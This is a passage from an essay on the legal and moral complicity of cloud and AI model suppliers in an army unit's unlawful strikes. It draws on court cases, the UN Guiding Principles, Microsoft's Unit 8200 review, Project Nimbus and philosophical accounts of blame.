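The facts closest to D's come from copyright law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), record companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, over its customers' piracy. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to copy music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for this, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

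All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. The record companies could prove that intent only by showing that Cox had induced the infringement or had tailored its service to it. Inducement means active encouragement, such as advertising software as a tool for piracy. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and knowing about the infringement while doing too little to stop it was not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that the majority seems to have abandoned an older test under which knowledge and a material contribution were sufficient.

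Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule far too narrow. She imagined a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the company could sign him up without risking liability.

D's lawyers would want to cite *Cox*, since D also continued to serve customers after a warning. But the decision depends heavily on the Copyright Act, which does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. The majority was reluctant to extend a form of liability that judges had created. Federal criminal law, by contrast, has an express statute on accomplices. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, a law firm's note on the case, mentions generative AI services among the businesses it may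 affect. That is plausible for copyright claims, but *Cox* gives AI companies no general immunity when their customers commit other wrongs.

D also has more knowledge and control than Cox did. Cox could trace a download to a connection but not to a particular person in the household, café or college that shared it, and it could not directly control what people did online. D knows which unit is asking and can read and refuse each request.

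### A nightclub and the gun makers

Justice Sotomayor would have decided *Cox* under the general law of aiding and abetting, which the Supreme Court had recently considered in two civil cases.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an attack by the Islamic State (ISIS) on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family said the companies had not done enough to remove the group. The US Supreme Court dismissed the claim, holding that an accomplice must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment. Their recommendation systems matched its content to users as they did any other content, and the connection between their services and the attack was weak.

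The Court said a company that provides routine services might still be liable if it provides them in an unusual way or sells sufficiently dangerous goods to a terrorist group, and it cited *Direct Sales* as a comparison.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) was also a civil suit, but it depended on the criminal law of complicity. A federal statute protects gun makers from most claims over other people's crimes, unless the makers knowingly break gun laws themselves, including by aiding illegal sales. Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided such sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were selling to traffickers who armed the drug cartels.

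The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The companies mostly sold to distributors, who then sold to both good and bad dealers. Failing to impose stricter controls on dealers was an omission, and the Court saw no sign that the companies wanted the illegal sales. Mexico also pointed to guns with Spanish names and military styling, but the Court noted that these appeal to many lawful buyers too.

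A model provider that sells through an integrator could use this ruling, particularly if it cannot tell which units use its model. The ruling helps D less, because D serves the guilty unit directly and could look up the answers that assisted the unit's strikes.

Knowledge still matters, because a court can sometimes infer intent from it, as Justice Sotomayor noted in her *Cox* opinion. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court may find that he intended to aid the shooting even if he did not want anyone shot. She did not think the facts about Cox supported such an inference, but the facts about D might if the unit's commander had told D's staff exactly what he was going to do with the next answer.

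### Open to all, or made for this customer

In several of these cases, the defendants won partly because they treated the criminals like everyone else. Lauria took messages for all his customers, and Twitter's algorithms handled ISIS videos much like other videos. When a company offers a service to millions of people on the same terms, it is hard to infer that it wants a particular customer to commit crimes.

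If D sells the army the same model that it sells to hospitals and travel agents, it has some of this protection. But an army's officials usually negotiate with the provider for months before the provider decides to accept the army as a customer, so D cannot plausibly claim that it hardly noticed who the customer was.

A military version of a model goes further, because the provider has changed the product to suit the customer. Claude Gov, for instance, is less likely than the public version to refuse requests about national security. A court following *Taamneh* could regard that as special treatment, but the customer would still be an army, whose work may be almost entirely lawful. Under the majority's definition in *Cox*, a military model is clearly not tailored to crime, because it has many lawful uses. Adapting the model can also count in the provider's favour, for example if the provider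 has trained it to recognise ambulances and school playgrounds so that officers can avoid them.

To infer purpose, a court should ask what the change was for. A provider might train a model to discuss missiles because an army has little use for one that refuses. That change would help with every strike, lawful or not. Suppose instead that the unit complains after 1 June that the model keeps reporting children near its targets, and D trains the next version to leave children out of its summaries. An officer planning a lawful strike needs to know about the children because he must weigh the expected harm to them, so the change mainly makes it easier to ignore them. A court could reasonably conclude that D made it to help the unit carry out strikes that it knew were unlawful.

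Supplier C could make the same change in its July version, so a sealed copy does not protect a provider here. If anything, C's quarterly deliveries give a prosecutor a series of dated design decisions to examine, presumably with written reasons. D's daily answers may involve no comparable decision, since nobody at D considers each one.

Embedded engineers are the most exposed to liability. A general service can run for months without anyone at the provider thinking about a particular attack, but an engineer at a military headquarters may spend an afternoon working on one. If the unit's officers discuss their plan to bomb a market in front of her and she then fixes the tool they are using to plan it, her help is directed to that attack in a way that running a data centre is not. She may also satisfy Article 25(3)(d), because she knows what the group intends. But the ICC tries only individuals,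 so a prosecutor could not use her knowledge or purpose to convict a director in California who never learned of the plan.

### A share in the proceeds of the wrong

Direct Sales had a stake in Tate's crime because it earned more when he sold more morphine illegally. An honest doctor would have ordered only a tiny fraction of what Tate ordered.

D earns almost nothing from the unlawful strikes. If D charges ten cents a request, the army pays $92,000 for the summer, including $1,840 for the targeting unit's requests. D earns $1.20 from the twelve answers that fed into unlawful strikes. If D charges a flat monthly fee, those answers add no revenue. D would earn as much if the unit obeyed the law, and probably more in the long run, since war crimes are bad for a supplier's reputation.

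A different contract could change this. If D received a bonus for every target the unit approved, it would gain from each unlawful approval, and its managers would have a reason to make the unit less careful. The bonus alone would not prove that they wanted crimes, since D would earn the same amount for a lawful target. The evidence would be much stronger if D's staff knew that the unit was meeting its quota by listing civilian houses and advised it on how to list more.

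D can reply that it wanted to make money and keep the army as a customer, and that this is not a purpose of facilitating crime. Under the purpose standard, that reply is usually right. Lauria wanted his monthly fees, and the court did not treat them as a stake in prostitution. Nearly every supplier hopes to be paid and to sell again, so if that hope counted as a criminal purpose, the purpose standard would be no stricter than the knowledge standard for anyone in business.

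But the reply fails in a court that requires only knowledge, or against a charge under Article 25(3)(d) based on knowledge of a group's intention. It also fails where the provider makes the crime easier in order to keep the customer. The engineer who searched for funerals wanted only her salary. A manager who approves the change that hides children from the summaries may want only a contract renewal, but he has chosen to get it by giving the unit the help it asked for. No court would accept the same defence from someone who drives a getaway car for a fee.

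The provider may also rely on its usage policy. If D's contract forbids unlawful attacks, D can argue that it did not intend them. The *Cox* majority gave some weight to this sort of evidence. It took the ban on infringement in Cox's terms, along with Cox's warnings and account suspensions, as signs that Cox was discouraging piracy. Bechrakis, in *Code of War*, is more sceptical of such assurances from AI companies, partly because they revise their limits. OpenAI, for example, dropped its general ban on military uses in 2024.

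A policy is good evidence of what a company intends if the company acts on it even when doing so loses it business. If D suspends the unit's account in June and loses the contract, it is unlikely to be accused of wanting the strikes. If D does nothing, the policy is weak evidence in its defence, though the prosecution must still prove purpose by other means. But if D's filter flagged the unit's requests as likely breaches of the policy, and D's staff switched the filter off for that one account after the unit complained about the delay, the policy would help the prosecution show that D had recognised the danger and removed the obstacle for the unit.

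## Carrying on after a warning

Criminal courts look back at what a supplier knew and wanted. But on 2 June, the morning after the report comes out, Supplier D's managers have to decide whether to answer another 200 requests that the targeting unit will send that day. The most widely accepted guidance for companies in this position is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011.

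### Causing a harm, contributing to it or being linked to it

Under the Principles, a company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, gave examples in 2017 when BankTrack, a campaign group, asked how this applied to banks. A bank that discriminates against women in hiring causes a harm by itself. A bank contributes to a harm if it finances a building project that clearly risks driving people from their homes, and never presses its client to reduce the risk. If a client endangers its workers by breaking safety rules it had agreed with its lenders to follow, the bank is only directly linked to that danger.

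The company's response depends partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the conduct of the party causing the harm. The official United Nations text sets out how a company should respond to each kind of involvement.

| Involvement | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Stop or prevent it, and help to remedy harm already done |
| Contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its own contribution, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to remedy harm already done |
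| Is directly linked to the harm | Use its leverage to try to prevent or reduce the harm; it need not provide a remedy |

The company's product must be linked to the harm. OHCHR says having the wrongdoer as a client is not enough. A company that runs the army's payroll is therefore not linked to the unlawful strikes just because the army pays it, but D is at least linked if the unit used D's answers to plan the strikes.

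A company that contributes to harm should stop contributing, but one that is only linked to it can stay for a while and try to persuade the customer to change. A company that wants to keep its customer therefore has good reason to describe itself as linked.

### How a linked company becomes a contributor

A company can move from being linked to an abuse to contributing to it without changing its product. OHCHR describes a continuum between the two. If a bank learns of a continuing abuse and, over time, fails to take reasonable steps against it, the bank "could eventually be seen to be facilitating" the abuse, and so contributing to it. OHCHR sets no deadline for these steps, which include raising the matter with the client's board, persuading other banks to do the same, and making further finance conditional on improvement.

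In OHCHR's view, lending money is an ordinary service that does not in itself make a bank a contributor to harm its client causes. The bank becomes a contributor if it fails to act on information that it had or should have had. If it takes reasonable steps, it remains only linked to the harm, even if the client ignores it and the harm continues. The phrase "should have had" also covers careless companies, which criminal courts would not normally treat as accomplices.

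This reasoning suits banks better than it suits D. A borrower decides how to spend a loan, but D computes an answer to each of the unit's requests, possibly including which building to hit. Suppose D has matched the requests to the strikes in the report and goes on ranking targets for the unit while writing worried letters to the defence ministry. OHCHR says that a company contributes if its actions make the harm more likely, and D's rankings do that from the first day. Despite the letters, D would still be contributing to the harm rather than merely linked to it. The gradual shift fits supplier B better, since its technicians maintain machines that the whole army uses.

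### Leverage and leaving

D can close the unit's account in a minute, but it has little leverage if the unit can get another model by the next morning. Supplier C cannot switch anything off, but it may have considerable leverage in June if the army badly wants the July version.

According to the UN's commentary, a company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should look for ways to gain some, such as offering the other party incentives or acting with other companies. An army can ignore one supplier more easily than it can ignore all of them. If none of this works, the company should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm to human rights that leaving would cause.

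The commentary says "consider" because leaving can make things worse, and because some relationships are "crucial". A relationship is crucial if it provides something essential to the company's business that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change before deciding whether to leave. As long as it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm and be prepared to accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

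Few large AI developers could call one army's contract crucial in this sense, because they have many other customers. The army may depend heavily on the developer, but that bears on the separate question of what harm leaving might do.

None of this is binding law, so a court could not fine D simply for breaching Principle 19. The general principles, as published online by Shift, a non-profit that promotes them, state that they create no new obligations under international law. The commentary adds that a company's responsibility to respect human rights is distinct from legal liability, which remains largely a matter for national law.

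The Principles still have some practical force. The commentary advises companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, and says they should respect the laws of war in armed conflict. It adds that careful checks will not automatically absolve a company that contributes to an abuse. Many companies adopt the Principles voluntarily. Microsoft says its human rights programme is aligned with them, so it is fair to judge Microsoft by them.

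### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. According to press investigations, it began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in 2022. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) writes that the unit had concluded that its own machines could not hold an entire population's calls.

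Microsoft had some warning before the details came out. AP began reporting in February 2025 on how the Israeli defence ministry was using Azure in the war in Gaza, as its later article *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) notes. Its employees were also protesting.

On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The company confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it had also given the government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

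Microsoft admitted in its May statement that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. It also could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its review therefore could not rule out that the military had used Microsoft's products to cause harm.

On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published their investigation of the phone calls. They reported that by July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (2025) repeats the finding that Unit 8200 had a customised and segregated area in Azure. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to research bombing targets in Gaza, and that the authorities had used them to blackmail and detain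 people in the West Bank.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian published its investigation, Microsoft disabled some subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Smith, told employees that Microsoft had done so because the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians.

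The reviewers read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

That thanks was deserved. But privacy does not explain why the May review found nothing, because the September evidence came from business records that Microsoft had been free to read all along. The later search was much easier because the Guardian's report had shown the reviewers where to look. Another possible explanation is that some people in the company already knew. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior figures worried that some staff at the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters about how Unit 8200 used Azure. Several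 employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. Microsoft has said that its chief executive and other senior executives did not know about the stored calls.

### What stopped and what went on

Microsoft stopped providing specific storage and AI services to one Israeli military unit. Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A spokesperson for a protest group told SiliconANGLE (2025) that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained intact.

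Unit 8200 had probably moved the calls before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit appears to have transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation. Intelligence sources said it planned to put the data on the Amazon Web Services cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment, so the destination remains unconfirmed. Unnamed Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data and the military had lost no operational capability.

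A document in an American criminal case casts some doubt on that assurance. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on court filings in the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had given the FBI six recordings of his calls. It said that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi's lawyers are using this to challenge the recordings. The report mentions no ruling, and the copies may still be usable.

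The move out of the Netherlands led the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the campaign group Ekō to ask Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025 to investigate Microsoft. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) quotes the council's claim that Microsoft helped the ministry take the surveillance data to Israel and opened its own inquiry only afterwards. (Amazon has data centres in Israel, so the data could have gone both to Israel and to Amazon.) Microsoft disputes the allegation. According to Particle News' *Irish regulator assessing complaints over Microsoft's role in Israeli surveillance*, it replied that customers control their own data and that this customer chose to move it.

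Microsoft has a reasonable defence if it merely failed to prevent the transfer, since a cloud customer can normally copy its own files without permission. But if its staff gave special help with the move after 6 August, they assisted the customer when the company had most reason not to. The complainants rely on documents from Microsoft employees, and no regulator has published a finding on them.

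Microsoft closed its inquiry on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the factual findings had not changed since September. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews when circumstances change, and better guidance and reporting channels for employees. It also said it would re-examine how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This could matter a great deal, because an employee with such a clearance may know exactly what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell Microsoft's head office.

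The five-page summary leaves out a good deal. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises it for not mentioning that managers, including the head, had left the Israeli subsidiary. It also confirms that the ministry still receives software, professional services, Azure and AI services from Microsoft.

Critics want Microsoft to go much further. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the September decision an important first step and urged the company to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributes to abuses. On 7 December 2026, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second formal warning. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the warning demanded the full findings and an independent investigation of every Israeli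 government contract that may contribute to violations.

A new complaint reached the Dutch data protection regulator on the same day. It concerns Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to ask Israel for permits to work, pray, see relatives or get medical care. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app* reports the complainants' claim that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands run some of the app's security and login functions. Permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their location. Microsoft said that it took the allegations seriously and would answer regulators' questions, but that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor customers' workloads. The Irish regulator was still waiting for Microsoft's answers about parts of the same app. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch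 privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that fines for some breaches can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

If the reporting on the calls is accurate, Microsoft was probably contributing to the surveillance for some time before it acted. It was hosting the calls, and OHCHR's test includes what a company should have known. By August 2025, Microsoft already had months of press reports, employees working directly with the unit, and billing records that turned out to contain the evidence. It responded much better to the precise allegation, giving up business with a powerful customer within two months and saying so publicly.

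The services Microsoft still provides are harder to judge. Translation software for the defence ministry is not linked to an abuse merely because another Microsoft service was. But after one review that missed the evidence, the company has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt, and a public account of what it has checked since would help. None of this establishes complicity in a war crime, since Microsoft's published findings on storage and AI services do not connect either to a particular strike.

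### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because its contract allowed it to. Google and Amazon may have given up that power.

In 2021 the two companies won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Microsoft also bid and lost, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. When Israel announced the deal, a finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender's terms barred the companies from shutting down their services or refusing them to particular government bodies.

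In October 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on leaked documents, that the contract prohibits Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials had wanted this protection because they feared that employees or shareholders would push the companies to withdraw over human rights concerns.

Google maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. It has also said that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. A further claim was that Google and Amazon had agreed to warn Israel secretly when foreign courts demanded its data. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. The contract is not public. Google's policy may well formally apply to Nimbus, but it would have little effect if Google had promised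 not to enforce it by suspending the service.

If the leaked terms are genuine, one of the companies could respond to a report as credible as the one about suppliers A to D by saying that it would like to stop but has no right to. OHCHR recognises that a contract may prevent a bank from ending a relationship over human rights, and that the bank's leverage will then probably be limited.

The excuse is weaker than it sounds because a cloud company bound by a contract, unlike supplier C, can still cut off the service. Doing so would mean a lawsuit and perhaps heavy damages, although a court might refuse to enforce a promise to go on helping with a crime if the company could persuade it that there was one. A company that keeps providing the service to avoid this expense is therefore choosing to do so.

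The decision to sign should also be examined separately. The UN's commentary says that companies should begin their checks as early as possible, because how they structure a contract can already increase or reduce the risk to human rights. OHCHR says the contract should ideally include a right to leave. A company that instead agrees never to suspend a military customer has agreed in advance to keep serving it even if there is a scandal. If the Guardian's account of the negotiations is right, the clause was included because such a scandal was possible.

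A company's responsibility for signing a contract depends on what it could foresee at the time. Nobody in 2021 could have predicted a particular strike in 2024, so signing alone would not make the company answerable for the strike as if it had known. But each day of later service is a new act, like supplier C's July delivery. Agreeing to the clause is therefore an earlier fault that does not excuse the later one. A supplier that gave up the power to stop is in a worse position than one that kept it, unless it had a strong reason to agree, such as when the contract covers a hospital system and patients would die if it went down.

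Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but it may have had less leverage over Unit 8200 afterwards. If the unit did move its recordings to Amazon, it replaced a supplier that could suspend its account with one that had reportedly promised not to.

### 2 June

Supplier A has nothing to switch off. Even without leverage, it is linked to the strikes if the unit keeps its target files on A's servers. A can refuse further orders and tell the army why. This might have some effect if the army is about to buy more servers, and a joint letter with B, C and D would have more effect.

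Supplier B can tell the army that the next repair depends on a proper investigation of the strikes. The threat takes effect only when something breaks. If the whole force shares the machines, the disk that fails may hold a field hospital's records. If B can identify the unit's machines, it should withhold repairs only from those.

Supplier C has the most leverage in the 29 days before its next delivery. Besides asking what the unit does with its model, it can ask the army not to use the model for target selection until someone has investigated the strikes. If the army refuses, C can withhold the July version. Because the April version would keep working, this would not suddenly endanger anyone at the front, but it might not save anyone that summer either. C could instead train the new version to refuse to rank targets, but the army's testers would probably notice and decline to install it.

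D could cut off the unit before lunch, and this would do more than anything the others can do. It could also get people killed. The unit may be using the model to translate intercepted calls that warn of an ambush, or to keep track of where its own troops are. Soldiers who have committed no crime could die if the service disappeared in the middle of an operation. Civilians might suffer too, if careful officers rely on the model to spot schools near a target and have to attack without it. (That argument carries little weight for officers who are bombing markets on purpose.)

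Berger urges companies to be extraordinarily cautious before they cut off a security agency, and warns that agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He also thinks courts and internal watchdogs are often too deferential to restrain such agencies, which leaves the supplier with more responsibility. Both points are sound, and they suggest that D should withdraw its help in stages, starting with the most dangerous.

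Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe, and with those that delay would make irreparable. Helping to choose people to kill comes first by either test. On 2 June, D should refuse the unit's requests to find or rank targets. Some of those requests are surely lawful, but D cannot tell which, and the unit can still choose targets without D. D could keep providing translation and warnings of attack for another two weeks while the army answers its questions or arranges a replacement. D need not restrict the other 98 per cent of the army's requests unless the report implicates other units.

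Translation may also contribute to unlawful strikes, so D would have to justify the risk of continuing for two weeks by pointing to the danger to soldiers. If the army does not answer by 16 June, D should close the account. A longer extension would be hard to defend, since the army would have had time to prepare.

D should also keep its logs. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings within days of a newspaper story, and the Shin Bet later could not access the original recordings of calls it had given to prosecutors. If D deletes the unit's requests when it closes the account, investigators may never find out which strikes its model helped with.

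## Why continuing to help may be morally worse than having helped

If supplier D ignores the report and answers every request the targeting unit sends until 31 August, most people will probably blame it more than supplier A, which sold its servers in January and has done nothing since. But D also knows more about the strikes, provides its help closer to the time of the strikes, and could stop at any time. An argument that continuing to help is a fault in its own right has to show that it adds to D's blame apart from these other differences.

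Philosophers disagree about what makes someone an accomplice, and a long relationship with the wrongdoer matters much more on some accounts than on others.

### Making a difference through someone else

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices, like principals, change what happens in the world, but do so through a principal. A man who pays a hitman is not the killer, but he must answer for bringing the killing about. Similarly, D does not bomb the market even if its model picked the market out, but it must answer for contributing to the bombing.

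On this account, help counts only if it actually helps. Gardner imagines someone who lends a burglar tools that she doesn't strictly need. If she breaks in with them, the lender is complicit, although she would have got in anyway. If she leaves them in her van, he has only tried to help. It may seem odd to blame him for a burglary that he could not have prevented by keeping his tools. Gardner replies that the lender contributed to the burglary that happened and has to justify that. He cannot cancel it out by pointing to the burglary that would have happened without him, unless he lent the tools in order to prevent that one. (Gardner gives much the same reply to arms dealers who say that somebody else would have made the sale.)

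On this view, as under the courts' test of substantial effect, A's January delivery can count as much towards an August strike as an answer D sends on the morning of the strike. But D has more to justify, because A made one sale, while D's managers decide to keep the customer's account open every time they discuss the report.

Gardner also thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone complicit in it. People are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, so this does not make everyone complicit in every wrong. Refusing to help is usually easier than stepping in, and achieves more. D can end its part in the strikes by refusing the unit's next request, whereas A would have to get its servers back from an army. A's inaction over the summer is therefore mostly excusable, but only because A can do so little. If A had delivery records that could help investigators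 find the unit's machines, it would have no such excuse for withholding them.

### Joining in

Christopher Kutz has argued that an accomplice need only raise the risk of a wrong. His book *Complicity* (2000) instead focuses on wrongs that people commit in groups. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blogger's account of a talk by Kutz, describes the two common assumptions he starts from: that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened.

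In a large group, every member may be able to deny both. When hundreds of bombers set fire to Dresden in 1945, the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind. If the two assumptions were right, it would be hard to hold any crew accountable for the fire. Kutz concludes that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whatever difference their own part makes. Each crew is therefore accountable for the raid, because it flew to do its share.

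Whether the four suppliers have joined the project depends on how it is described. If the project is the bombing of markets, none of them has joined it, and D's head of sales is not complicit even in August, because she does not see herself as doing her share of the bombing. If the project is the army's whole war, a provider that sends staff to the army's planning exercises and calls itself a partner may well have joined it, but that war may be mostly lawful. An engineer who hears the officers' plan and adjusts the model to suit it is a participant on either description.

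Kutz's account gives a lasting relationship more weight than Gardner's does. People who work together for months, each adjusting to what the other needs, often come to share a project, while a buyer and seller who meet once seldom do. A is therefore the least likely of the four to be complicit. But a long relationship is not enough by itself, since a cleaner who has emptied the unit's bins for ten years has not joined in its strikes.

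Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle to people who knowingly participate in a collective wrong, even if they do not intend it. That would cover D once it had matched the unit's requests to the strikes, and perhaps B and C. It might also cover someone who sells the unit coffee and knows about the strikes. The obvious reason to exclude her is that the coffee makes no difference to the strikes, but that brings back the difference-making condition that Kutz wanted to drop. Gardner's account therefore handles the suppliers better, although Kutz's explains why the embedded engineer seems so much worse than a colleague who maintains the data centre.

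### A formula for blame

Gardner and Kutz mainly ask who is an accomplice. To compare A with D, we also need to decide how much blame each deserves. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) ties a person's responsibility to the size of her causal contribution. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) considers other factors as well. It draws on emergency medical work in war zones, where aid can also help armed groups.

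They set a low threshold. A helper need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join him in any action, since knowingly contributing is enough. Above that threshold, Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on the badness of the wrong, the helper's responsibility for contributing, the size of the contribution, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives the formula in symbols. Written out, it is:

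blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A helper is responsible only if she acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, both that she was contributing to an act and that the act was wrong. If any of these conditions is not met, she bears no responsibility and no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame for it.

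Badness describes the wrong, not the person who committed it. In one of their cases, Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless he does. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. An accomplice can therefore deserve more blame than the principal. A frightened conscript who launches a missile under orders might be less blameworthy than the AI company officer who calmly renewed his unit's account.

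Contribution is the most complicated factor. Part of it is centrality, which Lepora and Goodin estimate from the different ways the wrong might happen. For example, the unit might choose its next market from the ranking that D's model produces (60 per cent likely), from its own analysts' study of drone footage (30 per cent), or from an informer's tip (10 per cent). Only the first requires D, so D's centrality is 0.6. If the unit has to send its orders through A's servers in all three cases, A's centrality is 1. The size of the contribution also depends on how close it is to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone can reverse it, and what part the helper played in the planning.

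Lepora and Goodin judge a helper's contribution by what she could expect when she acted. They would therefore count D's list of targets as a contribution even if the officer never opened it, because D had good reason to think he might. Gardner would call the unopened list a failed attempt to help. Lepora and Goodin's approach is more useful to D's managers, who have to decide before they know what the officer will do.

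The table applies the formula to the four suppliers, using invented values between 0 and 1. None of the suppliers shares the unit's purpose, so the second half of the formula is zero for all four.

| Supplier's help | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sells servers in January, with no warning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.048 |
| B: repairs a failed server in July | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.168 |
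| C: delivers the July version | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| D: answers the unit after the report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

C scores lower than B for responsibility because it cannot see whether the unit uses its model, and lower for contribution because the April version would have worked almost as well. Nobody can measure these quantities. Lepora and Goodin offer the formula only as a "decision heuristic", a rough aid to judgement, and it is most useful for seeing where a difference in blame comes from.

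D's score is more than six times A's. D's responsibility is four times A's, but its contribution is less than twice A's, so most of the gap comes from what D knew when it helped. None of the gap comes from continuing itself, because the formula has no term for it.

Changing one value can reverse the order. If the unit uses D's model almost entirely for rosters, and its officers seldom open the target lists, D's contribution might be only 0.05. D's blame would then fall to 0.032, less than A's.

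A would also be more to blame if it had read credible reports about the unit before it sold the servers. Its responsibility would then be 0.8, like D's, and its blame would be 0.192. If the unit also could not plan strikes without those servers, A's contribution might be 0.6 instead of 0.3. A's blame would then be 0.384, more than D's, although A has done nothing since January.

The second half of the formula is less convincing. If A's owner hates the people the army is bombing, and his shared purpose is rated 0.5, the formula adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, to his blame, which is twice what he had before. It would add the same amount if he had sold the unit a single cable. Sharing a murderer's purpose is a serious fault, but it is strange for it to add as much blame to a trivial contribution as to a large one.

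Christensen observes in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an arms exporter's plan succeeds once the weapons are sold, so the exporter loses nothing if rebels destroy them the next day. Unlike that exporter, D would lose future fees if the unit stopped using its model. But wanting a customer's fees does not mean sharing its criminal purpose, so zero is still the right value for shared purpose.

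Philosophers call the result *pro tanto* blame, which counts against someone but may be outweighed by other considerations. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the scheme to fertility clinics that push expensive extras of doubtful value. They argue that a doctor who knowingly takes part owes some real response, such as challenging the practice or reducing her own role, and that her response helps to determine whether she is to blame overall. By the same reasoning, D's score of 0.32 does not settle whether D is to blame overall if D spent the first two weeks of June moving soldiers' warnings to another supplier so that D could leave.

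### Is frequent or close help worse?

The contribution factor may support the view that continuing to help is worse. D helps far more often than A, and Lepora and Goodin say in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short later account of the book, that a contribution can be graded by its frequency.

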